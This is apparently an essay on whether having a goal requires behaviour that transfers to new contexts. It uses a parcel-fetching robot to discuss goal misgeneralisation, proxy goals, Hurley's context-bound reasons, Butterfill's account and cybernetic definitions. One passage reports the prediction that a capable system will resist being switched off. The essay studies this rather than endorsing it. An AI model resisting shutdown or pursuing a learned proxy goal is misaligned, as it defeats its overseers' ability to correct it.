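# Whether Goal-Directedness Requires Behaviour That Transfers Across Contexts

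## The question and the terms it needs

Behaviour is goal-directed when it is organised to bring about a particular outcome. Psychologists use the idea to separate purposeful action from habit, philosophers use it in accounts of action, and researchers in artificial intelligence use it to describe and predict the machines they train. People in these fields usually attribute a goal after watching a system succeed in a narrow range of conditions, such as a rat in one maze, an infant at one table, or a program on the tasks its developers chose. They disagree about whether such success is enough, or whether a system has a goal only if it would keep pursuing the outcome when conditions change.

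Suppose a company trains a robot to fetch a parcel in building A. The parcel always lies in the north-east corner of the post room, and by the end of training the robot brings it to the front desk every time. The company then moves the robot to building B, where the layout is different and the parcel lies on a shelf by the stairs. Four things might happen.

- The robot finds the parcel and brings it to the desk.
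- It steers neatly round people and furniture to the north-east corner of the new post room, where there is no parcel, and does the same on every trial.
- It heads for the parcel but comes to a door with a round knob, which building A did not have, and cannot open it.
- It wanders, with no pattern that anyone can find.

Any of these robots could have had the same perfect record in building A. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case, in which an agent in a simulated world had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers gave it a partner that took a wrong order, it followed just as skilfully, which is usually called goal misgeneralisation. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count getting stuck as a failure of capability, but from the behaviour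 alone one could equally classify it as wandering.

"Context" here means the surroundings and task conditions in which a system acts, including those it trained in. "Transfer" means that the system continues to pursue the same goal when the context changes. A system can pursue a goal without achieving it. The robot at the door failed to get the parcel, but it seems fair to say that it kept pursuing that goal.

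### What transfer might have to do with goals

The sentence "goal-directedness requires transfer" can make three quite different claims, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The strongest version of the claim is that transfer is part of what having a goal is. On this reading, a robot that would not pursue parcels anywhere outside building A never had the goal of fetching parcels, however good its record in that building. Rohin Shah comes close to this view in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, which compares two players of noughts and crosses. The first works out the best move from the rules by looking ahead through the possible replies (the minimax procedure), and the second looks up each move in a giant table. They play exactly the same games. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first player still plays perfectly, while the second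 loses to almost anybody. Shah suggests that an agent is goal-directed when there is some goal such that one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve that goal. He has to exclude contrived goals such as "do whatever this table lists", since otherwise every possible behaviour would qualify, and he admits that he does not know how to draw that line in theory.

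A more modest claim is that transfer is evidence of a goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a rat that has learned, with little training, where to find water in a maze. If the rat stops going to the old place after the water is moved, researchers take this as evidence that it represents a goal. Abel and Ho think that flexibly combining goals with new knowledge is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour, but they say they are not offering necessary and sufficient conditions. This evidence can mislead in both directions. A robot that simply goes to north-east corners will pass the test in building B if the parcel happens to be in one, and a robot that does have the parcel as its goal will fail if its camera doesn't work in the new lighting.

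Another claim is that transfer shows which goal a system has. In building A, "fetch the parcel" and "go to the north-east corner" predict the same movements, so watching the robot there cannot distinguish them, but watching it in building B can. Shah and colleagues point out that several goals may be consistent with what a system does in a given setting. Each new context rules out some of these goals but leaves others, so a robot that brings the right parcel in building B might still be after either parcels or brown boxes.

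Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. Suppose an engineer thinks that a goal is an inner representation that steers the machine. She opens up the robot, finds a stored description of the parcel that guides its movements, and concludes that the robot already had the goal in building A, before anyone moved it. She denies that transfer is part of having a goal, but she can still treat success in building B as evidence of one, because a robot with such a representation is more likely to succeed there. Her colleague thinks that transfer is part of having a goal, because to have this goal is to be disposed to pursue parcels across a wide range of buildings. Yet he considers the robot's success in building B weak evidence, because the parcel there lay in a convenient corner.

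The robot that marches to the empty corner is the hardest case for anyone who treats the claims as one. It carried over the pursuit of a corner but not the pursuit of parcels. So even someone who thinks having a goal requires transfer should conclude only that this robot lacks the goal its trainers intended, not that it has no goal. The wandering robot's behaviour, by contrast, gives no basis for inferring which goal it has. Until someone has checked the camera, that behaviour is only weak evidence that the robot has no goal at all.

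### Five changes of context

A context can change in other ways besides a new building. The changes that matter in the literature fall into roughly five kinds, from less to more demanding.

1. A new starting point or an obstacle. The robot sets out from the loading bay, or finds a trolley across the corridor. Very simple devices can cope with changes like this. A thermostat, which the philosopher Susan Hurley discusses in *Making sense of animals*, reaches the same target by different outputs in different conditions, and she does not think that it acts for reasons.
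2. A changed link between action and result. Pressing a buzzer used to make the clerk hand over the parcel, and now it does nothing. Psychologists have a standard version, contingency degradation, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes: an animal learns to press a lever for food, the experimenters then deliver the food whether or not it presses, and it presses less.
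3. A changed value of the result. The customer cancels the order, so that the parcel is no longer worth fetching. With animals, experimenters let the subject eat its fill of one food, or pair the food with nausea, and see whether it goes on working for it.
4. New surroundings with the same task. This is the move to building B.
5. A different subject matter with the same logical structure. The robot has learned that a parcel missing from one of two rooms must be in the other, and it now has to find a missing file in one of two folders.

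Hurley illustrates the last of these with a monkey who sees that A dominates B and that B dominates C. Without having seen A and C together, the monkey registers that A dominates C and uses this for various ends. Yet she might be unable to infer that tree A has more fruit than tree C from the fact that A has more than B and B more than C. Hurley offers this as a possibility, not a finding, but it shows that a creature could be flexible about means and ends within one domain and still be unable to make the same kind of inference in another.

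The order of the list is rough, and evidence from rats, which Hurley takes largely from the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, suggests that each item does not presuppose the one before it. Rats approach the place where food normally arrives. This behaviour is sensitive to the food's value, since they immediately approach less if the food becomes associated with nausea. It is not sensitive to the link between approaching and getting food, since they still approach when doing so causes the food not to arrive. Lever pressing for the same food shows nearly the opposite pattern. Rats press less when pressing no longer produces food, but after sugar has become associated with nausea, they keep pressing until they have had contact with the sugar again.

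### How trained agents choose

Much of the evidence about artificial systems comes from reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment, observes the resulting state and receives a numerical reward. From this experience it has to learn a policy, a rule that maps its observations to actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. In the simplest case, the policy is a function π, where π(s) = a means that the agent takes action a in state s.

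Textbooks commonly say that such an agent's goal is to maximise reward, which describes the purpose of the training but leaves open what the finished policy pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a system trained on an objective may learn to pursue a proxy for it instead. The company rewarded its robot for parcels, but a policy of going to the north-east corner and carrying whatever lay there to the desk would have earned the same reward.

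Agents also differ in how they choose. *Motivational control of habits* explains that model-free choice retrieves stored values of actions from memory, whereas model-based choice uses an internal model that relates possible actions to future states of the world. A model-free robot turns left at the water cooler because it has learned that doing so tends to bring a reward. A model-based robot traces each route on a map and takes the one that ends at the parcel. If someone blocks the left-hand corridor, the model-based robot only has to correct its map, while the model-free robot has to learn new values by trial and error. People seem to use both methods. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, give the example of learner drivers, who plan each manoeuvre at first and later change gear without thinking about it.

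Psychologists pair model-based choice with goal-directed action and model-free choice with habit, but the discussion under the essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* contains two good reasons not to treat the pairs as equivalent. One reader objects that strong game-playing programs such as OpenAI Five were model-free and still look fairly goal-directed. Another describes a program that gets through mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. It has no model, yet it works in every maze whose walls all connect. The program can therefore handle new surroundings, but presumably not a change in value, because nothing in its rule would make it stop if the exit were no longer worth reaching.

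*EVOKE* (2026) shows how far a trained policy can depend on the situation at the expense of the goal. It tested agents on 812 pairs of decisions from 134 games they had not seen in training. The two decisions in each pair had the same game state, history and available actions but different goals, and no action made progress towards both goals. A policy that had not been trained on such swapped goals ranked a correct action first under both goals in 19.5% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random choice. The policy therefore took some account of the goal, but in more than half of its errors it picked the action that was right for the other goal. Training on data with altered goals more than doubled the score, which suggests that the weakness came at least partly from the policy's earlier training.

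### A goal and a reason

*Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) asks why someone starts to run when she notices that the last bus is about to leave. She may think that running will get her to the bus before it leaves, or that the driver will see her running and wait. Or she may have neither thought and feel only dismay at the prospect of missing it.

In every version she acts for a goal, because her behaviour is directed at an outcome, whether or not she is aware of why it leads there. An agent acts for a reason when she acts because of a consideration that favours the action and counts as her own. If the runner runs because she thinks the driver will wait, she clearly acts for a reason too. The case of the runner who feels only dismay is disputed because philosophers disagree about whether a consideration becomes the agent's own through her awareness of it or through something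 else, such as its role in the mechanism that produces the action.

The parcel robot raises both issues. If it succeeds in buildings B, C and D, that is good evidence about what its goal is, but it may still be unclear whether anything that favours its route counts as the robot's own reason for taking it. Transfer might also matter differently for reasons than for goals. Hurley's monkey could have reasons that are fully her own when she deals with rivals, but no corresponding reasons when she looks for fruit.

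### Predicting a system outside its training

Developers can test a system only in conditions they can arrange, but they release it into others. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts that this difference will matter more as systems learn from fewer examples, because their behaviour on complex tasks will depend increasingly on how they generalise to situations unlike their training data.

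The statement "the robot has the goal of fetching parcels" implies different things depending on whether transfer is part of having a goal or only evidence of having one. If transfer is part of having a goal, the statement is partly a prediction about the robot's behaviour in building B, and someone who has watched it only in building A has little basis for making it. If transfer is only evidence, the statement could be true even if the robot did nothing useful in building B. Two people who agree that the robot has this goal may therefore expect different behaviour from it.

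*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) makes the uncertainty explicit by considering every goal that fits the training rewards, which it calls the training-compatible goal set. It derives predictions about new situations by assuming that training picks a goal from this set at random, which it acknowledges is a simplification. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended objective. If they are right, the choice is far from random, and training is more likely to produce "go to the corner" than "fetch the parcel".

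The distinction between the robot at the corner and the robot at the door also matters in practice. Practice with round knobs should fix the second robot's problem, but more skill would only get the first robot to the wrong corner faster. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* similarly notes that a better model of the world can make a planner more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent system causes accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

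The reasoning about the parcel robot also supports a more serious prediction, that a capable system will resist being turned off because it cannot achieve its goal once it is off. This prediction rests on attributing a goal to the system, and it concerns a situation the system may never have faced. Shah warns that observers sometimes attribute goals to a system because they know too little about it to have a better model. In that case, "it is pursuing a goal" mostly describes their ignorance, and they should be much less confident about what the system will do in extreme situations.

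## Acting for a goal and acting for a reason: the philosophical arguments

Philosophers who ask what it takes to act for a reason usually have people and animals in mind, but their answers also bear on the parcel robot. They disagree about how widely an agent must be able to apply a consideration beyond the situation in which it first acts on it. On some accounts, the agent need not be able to apply it anywhere else, so long as the behaviour has the right history. On others, an agent has no reasons until it can use what it knows in thinking about any subject.

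### Two kinds of purposive action

Butterfill separates actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. He calls the first kind "information-based but unreflective" and reserves "done for reasons" for the second. A runner who chases the bus in simple dismay acts unreflectively. So does Ayesha, who kisses Tom to console him and surprises herself. She knows what the kiss is for, but not why it should console him. Once she works that out, she carries on kissing him for the same purpose, but Butterfill thinks her action is now of a different kind.

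He bases this contrast on a theoretical dispute about what determines an agent's reasons. Ashwin buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. They might cheer her up because she likes lilies, or she might dislike lilies but appreciate being given flowers. Either fact would justify the purchase, but both need not be Ashwin's reasons. What would make one of them his reason rather than the other?

A Mentalist, in Butterfill's terminology, thinks that Sarah's liking lilies is Ashwin's reason for buying them because he acts on the belief that she likes them. A Teleologist thinks it is his reason because of the function of his action. On Ruth Millikan's version, that function depends on history. Buying lilies has cheered people up before, partly because the recipients liked lilies, and those successes explain why Ashwin does it now. On Rowland Stout's version, the function depends on what an action of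 this type is theoretically suited to bring about. On both versions, Sarah's liking lilies is Ashwin's reason because his action needs it to achieve its purpose in the normal way. Someone could know this without knowing anything specific about what Ashwin believes.

The two sides can agree about every case like this one. A Teleologist can define Ashwin's belief by the conditions under which the actions it causes normally succeed, and so conclude that he believes Sarah likes lilies. A Mentalist can argue in the opposite direction, from what Ashwin believes to what counts as normal success. They disagree about which fact explains the other, so watching Ashwin in more flower shops would not help to decide between them.

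Suppose that the robot goes to the north-east corner in order to get the parcel. Parcels always lay there during training, which explains why going there worked and why the robot does it now. On a historical Teleologist's view, the robot's reason for going there then seems to be that the parcel is in that corner. Oddly, this would remain its reason in building B, where the parcel is not there. The robot can have this reason even if its behaviour does not transfer. But the argument assumes that the robot has the purpose of getting the parcel, just as the lilies example assumes that Ashwin intends to cheer Sarah up. Butterfill cites a standard test for purpose, on which having the goal might lead to any of a range of actions and normally leads to the most appropriate one. This test requires some flexibility, but it does not require the range to extend to a new building.

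Butterfill thinks Mentalists and Teleologists are each right about different actions. Against the Mentalist, he cites experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which rats seem to act purposively, although they presumably cannot think about their reasons. Against the Teleologist, he describes Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha while knowing that bad driving won't impress her. Tom is being irrational. He has a purpose, so he isn't in a blind frenzy, and he has no false belief about what Ayesha likes. Calling him irrational requires counting Ayesha's being unimpressed among the considerations that should govern what he does, and her being unimpressed can hardly be a condition for his overtaking to succeed. A Teleologist could perhaps reply that some mechanism in Tom has the function of bringing his driving into line with what he knows, and that it is failing here.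 That failure would make Tom defective, but it isn't obvious that it would make him irrational.

Another of Butterfill's examples matters more for machines. Richard favours a subordinate because he believes she is wealthy, and he wants her to think well of him. He also believes that favouritism doesn't impress wealthy people, but he can't help himself. His belief about her wealth causes what he does, yet her wealth isn't his reason for doing it. So information can steer behaviour without being the agent's reason. An engineer might find that a stored description of the parcel guides the robot's movements, but Butterfill's Mentalist would also want the robot to register that description as counting in favour of its route.

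### Hurley's argument for reasons bound to a context

Hurley does not require this kind of awareness. She holds that even an unconscious reason can be the agent's own, and first made her case in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003).

1. A reason for action is the agent's own only if the agent is flexible about means and ends and is capable of making mistakes.
2. To be flexible about means and ends, an agent must be able to combine one end with different means, and one means with different ends, depending on what it perceives.
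3. This flexibility does not require inferential promiscuity, which is the capacity to use a piece of information in reasoning on any subject.
4. The capacity to make mistakes does not require inferential promiscuity either.
5. So an agent without inferential promiscuity can act for reasons of its own, and those reasons may be bound to particular contexts.

The example of the monkey who works out that A dominates C, but cannot make the same inference about fruit trees, is meant to support step 3. Her information about A and C is not tied to one response. She might use it to decide whom to avoid at a feeding place, for example, or whom to seek out as an ally, so she can separate her means from her ends and recombine them. But she cannot separate the form of the inference from its subject, so she does not see that "more than" works for fruit in the same way as "dominates" works for rivals.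 Hurley suggests that evolution might have provided the inference only where it was most valuable. She adds in a note that primates in the wild make such inferences about social rank from a young age, but need intensive training to make them about other things in the laboratory.

She says she needs only the possibility of such a monkey. That seems right for step 3, since one possible case is enough to show that means-end flexibility does not entail inferential promiscuity. A merely possible case would not show that any actual monkey acts for reasons.

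The requirement about mistakes is harder to meet. For Hurley, an agent acts for reasons only if there is a difference between choosing the wrong means to one end and choosing the right means to another. Hurley's example is a thermostat that varies its output to keep a room at 17 degrees. Its dispositions don't settle whether it is aiming at 20 degrees and failing or aiming at 17 and succeeding. The robot in the empty corner raises the same problem, because it might be trying to fetch parcels and failing, or trying to visit corners and succeeding.

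Hurley thinks that two additions can make the difference. One is internal complexity. A system might predict the feedback from its own outputs, try out alternative actions without performing them, trade off the parts of a complicated target, or use one control system to set the target of another. The other is an external context that gives the system a function, as evolution does for animals. This allows a difference between what an animal does and what it is supposed to do. Prediction errors alone are not enough. The part of the system that predicts feedback can go wrong and need retuning, but Hurley regards this as a local glitch, not a mistake by the whole animal.

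A thermostat's makers give it a function, so on this account what it lacks must mainly be complexity. Hurley doesn't say how much complexity is enough. She asks whether complexity and function together make mistakes possible and is "inclined to say yes", but she admits that she has no knockdown argument.

Hurley's fallback is that having concepts would not solve the problem. Suppose someone has full conceptual abilities but draws transitive inferences only in social contexts. He could be misapplying the rule of transitivity, or correctly following a "stransitivity" rule that applies only in social contexts. This is a version of the puzzle about rule-following that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein, and it arises for anyone who follows rules. The point is a good defence of animals, since a problem that human speakers also have can't be held against a monkey. It helps less in deciding a particular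 case, because Hurley's solution relies on the system's function, and the robot's function could be either fetching parcels or going to corners.

### How far a reason has to generalise

Hurley thinks that acting for a reason requires some ability to generalise it, though perhaps only within certain contexts. She finds it implausible that a creature could act for a reason in a particular case without being able to generalise that reason at all. But she does not think an agent must infer everything that follows from its reason, because people can't do that either. Her view is a limited version of the claim that transfer is constitutive, and it concerns reasons, not goals.

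An ability can be "context-bound" in Hurley's sense and still extend to new cases. Her monkey is limited to social contexts, but it has never seen A and C together, so its ability extends beyond the pairs it has observed. A robot that could find parcels anywhere in building A, including rooms where none had lain before, would be somewhat like the monkey. A robot that could only repeat one trained route would be much narrower than anything Hurley describes, and her argument does not support the view that it acts for a reason.

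People are context-bound too, to some extent. Hurley mentions evidence that they detect violations of a conditional rule far more reliably when the violation amounts to cheating on a social bargain than in many other contexts, even where the logic is the same. She argues that people still have the general conceptual ability but do not always use it, and that their use of language is evidence that they have it. This is a fair answer, but it means that an agent that fails in a new context may either lack the ability or have it and not use it. Someone studying a monkey or a robot usually cannot use language as evidence to decide between the two.

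Hurley concedes that the disagreement is partly about words. One could say that the monkey has rudimentary concepts, and that only full concepts are free of context. She would be happy to restate her view this way, because her substantive point is about how much generality a reason needs.

### The case for demanding more

Much of the demanding view's appeal comes from the theory of thought. Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint. As *The generality of particular thought* formulates it, someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G and *a* is H, and that *b* is F and *c* is F, for some reasonable range of things and properties. So if the robot can think that the parcel is in the corner, it must also be able to think that the parcel is on the shelf and that the trolley is in the corner.

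An example shows why someone might insist on this. A robot could have an internal state that occurs only when the parcel is in the corner, and that only ever makes the robot turn left. We could describe the state as the thought that the parcel is in the corner, but we could equally well describe it as a signal to turn left, because no part of it stands for the parcel or the corner. If reasons are thoughts that favour actions, the robot has no reason for turning left.

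Inferential promiscuity supports the same conclusion, because it bears on whether information belongs to the agent or only to a part of it. Stephen Stich used the term for a mark of belief, which is that a belief can combine with many others in inference. He gave an example from grammar. On a common view in linguistics, a speaker's mind stores the rules of her language. If she is also a linguist, a stored rule might refute a colleague's theory about such rules, but she cannot use it as a premise unless she also comes to believe it. The rule shapes everything she says, but it is not one of her reasons for saying it. A defender of the demanding view will suspect that the monkey's information about rank likewise belongs to some mechanism in the monkey and not to the monkey itself.

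This comparison isn't quite fair to Hurley, because the monkey can use her information for various goals, whereas the stored rule of grammar has only one use. But the monkey's information still seems to fall between a stored rule and a belief, and anyone who thinks the monkey acts for reasons has to explain why that is enough.

Hurley reports a more direct argument from the philosopher Bill Brewer. Brewer thinks that giving a reason means identifying the premise and conclusion of an inference. For the reason to be the subject's own, she must be in a mental state that has the premise as its content, which requires having every concept in the premise. Hurley objects that Brewer is really thinking about perception and belief, and mentions action mostly in parentheses. She argues that a reason to do something is not a reason to believe that one should do it. If it were, it would be hard to understand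 how reasons for action can truly conflict. Someone can have a reason to stay and also a reason to leave, although it can't be true both that she should stay, all things considered, and that she should leave.

Hurley seems right that practical reasons are not theoretical conclusions about what to do, but her reply doesn't solve the whole problem. The monkey still has to register that A dominates C, and Evans's constraint is about what entitles anyone to describe her state that way. A weaker constraint would help Hurley. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for Evans's strong version and offers a new argument for a weaker one. The monkey might well satisfy a weak constraint, since she can presumably recombine A, B and C in thoughts about rank, even if she can't do the same with trees. The dispute would then be about how wide the range of recombination has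 to be.

Another proposed requirement for goal-directed action has little to do with the range of contexts in which the behaviour occurs. In *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, Marcus develops an idea from Elizabeth Anscombe and Matthew Boyle that the capacity for speech and reasoning transforms animal action rather than merely adding to it. He doesn't deny that cats have intentions. A cat stalking a bird slinks rather than scrambles because it is stalking, and Marcus concludes that it must know what it is doing. By contrast, the right ventricle of the heart pumps blood towards the lungs without knowing anything.

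According to Marcus, only rational creatures have the power to determine which ends are worth pursuing. A person can decide to catch a mouse and do nothing about it until tomorrow, whereas a cat's aim exists only in what the cat does, including hiding and waiting. When a cat paws open a cupboard because it knows where the treats are, its knowledge is more than a cause of the pawing but not a reason in the full sense.

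Marcus says explicitly that the key difference is qualitative, not a matter of how many different things a creature can intend. If he is right, success in buildings B, C and D would bring the robot no closer to acting for reasons in the full sense. Such success might be excellent evidence that the robot has a goal without being any evidence that it acts for a reason. Marcus calls his sketch programmatic and leaves open whether the line between rational and non-rational agency coincides with the line between humans and other animals. Still, his view shows that a standard for acting for reasons can be very demanding without requiring transfer.

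### Whether "reason" is the right word

Two commentaries on Hurley's 2003 paper question her vocabulary more than her argument. Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with her that there is a lot of territory worth mapping between stimulus-response machines and full intentional agents. But he doubts that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and reasons, is the right tool for mapping it. Perhaps the main function of folk psychology is social, to help people make sense of one another, coordinate and assign responsibility. If so, Sterelny sees no point in applying it to nonhuman minds, since these needs do not arise with them. Or perhaps it is a theory of how minds work inside, but if it is a poor theory of human minds, it is unlikely to be a better one of animal minds.

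Peter Godfrey-Smith's comment, *Folk Psychology Under Stress* (2003), raises the underlying question of whether everyday psychological categories are even meant to pick out features of the mind's causal organisation. He calls these features "wiring-and-connection facts". *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World* explains that these are facts about a creature's internal organisation and how that organisation tracks the world outside. If "the monkey acts for a reason" reports facts of this kind, one would have to look inside the monkey to check it. If it does not, Hurley needs to explain what it does report.

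Hurley answers that citing an animal's reasons describes capacities of the whole animal. The internal machinery that produces these capacities need not have the same structure as the reasons. She thinks rationality would not be threatened even if the brain were a reliable but inscrutable "bowl of spaghetti". On the social function of folk psychology, she points out that many people have coordinated more with animals than with humans from distant cultures. People also want to make sense of others they will only ever read about, including fictional characters.

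The reply about social function is fairly convincing, but the one about internal organisation is less complete, because Hurley rejects the requirement that the two levels match without arguing against it. She also calls worries about look-up tables "overwrought" and biologically irrelevant. That may be reasonable for monkeys, but it doesn't help with machines, since anybody could put Shah's table for noughts and crosses on a laptop.

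In *Folk Psychology as a Model*, Godfrey-Smith suggests treating folk psychology as a model rather than a theory. A theory makes commitments about how the world is, whereas a model-builder describes a hypothetical structure and uses it to help understand an actual system. One might then say only that the model of an agent with reasons fits the monkey well among rivals and badly among fruit trees. Sterelny's complaint would lose some of its force, because nobody expects a model to fit everywhere. Either way, the tests would be just as useful without the word "reason", since someone who wants only to map control systems still needs to know whether the robot changes its route when somebody closes a corridor.

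### A planner that knows one building

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) assumes that agency comes in a range of forms and argues that artificial systems that learn by reinforcement satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. Elsewhere, he connects this with the way such learning gives rise to goals. He argues that systems that also use a model of their environment to search forward are capable of a form of agency "which may reasonably be called action for reasons". *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher bar for agency, treating the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of an agent. A purely model-free learner would presumably not count as an agent at all by that standard.

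The model-based robot uses its map for forward search. It works out where each available action would take it, does the same for the actions after that, and takes the first step of the sequence with the best predicted result.

This is arguably action for reasons. The robot turns left because its model predicts that turning left leads to the parcel, and it would have gone right if the model had predicted otherwise. The prediction both favours the action and explains it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly ties a formal definition of intention to the reasons for a decision. The model-free robot, by contrast, need not represent where turning left leads.

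Now suppose that the planner's model is a map of building A only, with 40 places and 60 stretches of corridor. If the company tells the planner to take parcels to the loading bay instead of the front desk, the planner can run a new search without further training. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* describes the same advantage in an agent with a bird's-eye model of a maze, which can adapt to new goals without trial and error. The planner can also get round a closed corridor, so it can pursue one end by different means as well as use one means for different ends. It therefore meets Hurley's requirement of flexibility inside building A.

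In building B, the planner still searches its map of building A and ends up somewhere useless. This is a failure of capability, like that of the robot at the round doorknob, and a new map would fix it. It seems strange to say that this failure shows the planner had no reasons in building A. If it acts for reasons at all, its reasons are limited to one building, much as the monkey's are limited to social life. Butlin's claim, as he states it, requires a model and a search, but does not specify how much of the world the model has to cover.

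So the changes that matter most for acting for a reason may be those within familiar surroundings, such as a new destination or an action that no longer leads where it used to. Taking the robot to building B also tests whether its knowledge carries over.

A table that gives the next step from each of the 40 places in building A towards each of the other 39 has 1,560 entries. With enough practice, a model-free learner could fill in this table, and it would then cope with every change of destination without working out any consequences. Butlin's condition separates this learner from the planner, because it concerns how a system chooses. Hurley's requirement of flexibility might not separate them, because she is interested in capacities rather than architecture.

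Closed corridors make the table much less plausible. If each of the 60 stretches can be open or closed, there are 2^60 possible patterns, about a billion billion, and the table would need separate entries for each pattern that changes the best route. A robot that takes short routes to arbitrary destinations under arbitrary closures is almost certainly not looking them up. The program that follows the right-hand wall would still work under many closures, but it would not take short routes. Varied tests in one building could therefore be better evidence of forward search than a single success in another building, which could be luck.

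However, the robot's use of forward search does not show what it is after. A planner needs some way of ranking the situations it predicts, and training might have taught this one to rank "standing in the north-east corner" above everything else. On Butlin's view, it would presumably still act for reasons, but these would be reasons for getting to corners, which it would plan impeccably to reach. With a correct map of building B, it would head for the north-east corner there, so moving the robot to new surroundings does help to identify its goal.

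The planner also does less well by other standards. When it expects a parcel and finds an empty floor, it has so far only made a wrong prediction, which Hurley would count as a local glitch. One would need to know the robot's function to say that the robot as a whole has made a mistake. Butterfill would ask whether the planner is aware that its prediction favours the route. It takes the route it ranks highest and cannot act against that ranking, as Tom acted against his own view of what would work. If a fault made it take the lowest-ranked route, one would call it broken, not irrational. So Butterfill would probably group it with the rats, as purposive but unreflective. He and Butlin could agree about everything the planner does and still disagree about whether it acts for reasons, because they mean different things by "acting for a reason".

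### What argument can settle about the robot

Such arguments can show that some inferences about the robot are bad. If Hurley's monkey is possible, the robot's failure in building B does not prove that it had no reasons in building A. If Butterfill or Marcus is right about what a full-blown reason involves, success in building B does not prove that the robot has any. If the robot can only repeat one route, even Hurley's relatively generous account gives no grounds for saying that it acts for a reason.

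The philosophical arguments cannot show whether this particular robot has a map or a table, or whether it ranks parcels above corners. Finding out requires testing the robot or looking inside it.

They also leave it unclear what counts as a single context. Hurley can treat dominance and foraging as separate because they look separate and evolution might plausibly have shaped them separately. The division between building A and building B is less clear. They could be two contexts or two instances of a single "offices" context, and the robot's failure in building B looks much more damaging if they are the same context. Even the weaker forms of the generality constraint need some "reasonable range", and what is reasonable may depend on why someone wants to know. A company that plans to put the robot in a hundred offices has reason to require a wider range than one that will keep it in building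 A.

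## Goals defined by what a system would do or was selected to do

The question of how wide a range of conditions an agent must cope with applies to goals as well as to reasons. One tradition in the philosophy of science defines a system's goals entirely by how it behaves across a range of conditions, whether or not it has thoughts or reasons.

The tradition grew out of wartime engineering. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project did not succeed, but as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between its current state and a target state.

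Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study machines and animals only by their inputs and outputs. They called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition because its error at each moment controls what it does next. A clock doesn't, even though people design clocks for a purpose, because its movement works towards no final condition. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but Daniel Dennett later built his account of the intentional stance around interpretation.

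### Plasticity and persistence

Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel looked for something more exact. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises their approach in two definitions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it stays on its path to the outcome by compensating for disturbances "within a certain range", where a disturbance is anything that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon hunting in a field is plastic because it heads for its prey from wherever it starts, and persistent because it adjusts its flight when the prey moves. Neither definition contains a word like "goal" or "aim", because these philosophers wanted to explain goals in purely mechanical terms.

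Tugby's *Teleology* sets out Nagel's version in more detail. Suppose a system with parts A, B and C is in a state G or on its way there. A "primary variation" is a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is directed towards G if the other parts then change in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back. For example, if someone bumps into the parcel robot and turns it by 20 degrees, it will hit the wall unless its steering changes. The steering does change, and the robot gets back on course.

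A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. Nagel excluded it by requiring that the states of the parts be independent, meaning that no law of nature fixes one given the others at the same moment. The governor on a steam engine passes this test, because once someone unhooks it from the engine, its arms can be in any position at any engine speed. The forces on the ball fail it, because the laws of motion fix them together. One could instead accept that the ball is goal-directed to a very low degree.

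On this analysis, having a goal requires some transfer. A robot that could follow only one route from one starting point, and stopped whenever anything got in its way, would not have a goal. But the words "within a certain range" don't specify how much transfer is required. Braithwaite required only that a system be able to reach the outcome in more than one set of environmental conditions. Nagel thought that goal-directedness comes in degrees, increasing with the range of variations, and suggested that there might be no clear cut-off. Tugby is inclined to accept goals even where the degree is fairly low. On any of these views, a robot that gets round people and trolleys in building A is already goal-directed there, and its failure in building B shows a limit on the range of conditions in which it can reach its goal.

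Nagel's scale also cannot rank every pair of systems. Suppose one robot can reach its goal from 1,000 places in building A and nowhere else, while another can reach its goal from one place in each of 50 other buildings. Neither range includes the other, so neither robot is more goal-directed by this measure. Comparing them would require deciding whether coping with a new building matters more than coping with a new starting point.

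### Goals that a system never reaches

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light. If it overshoots, it gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as he brings a glass of water to his mouth, until the water spills. The patient clearly has the goal of drinking. But if a goal is an outcome a system reaches by various routes, it is unclear how anything could have a goal it never reaches.

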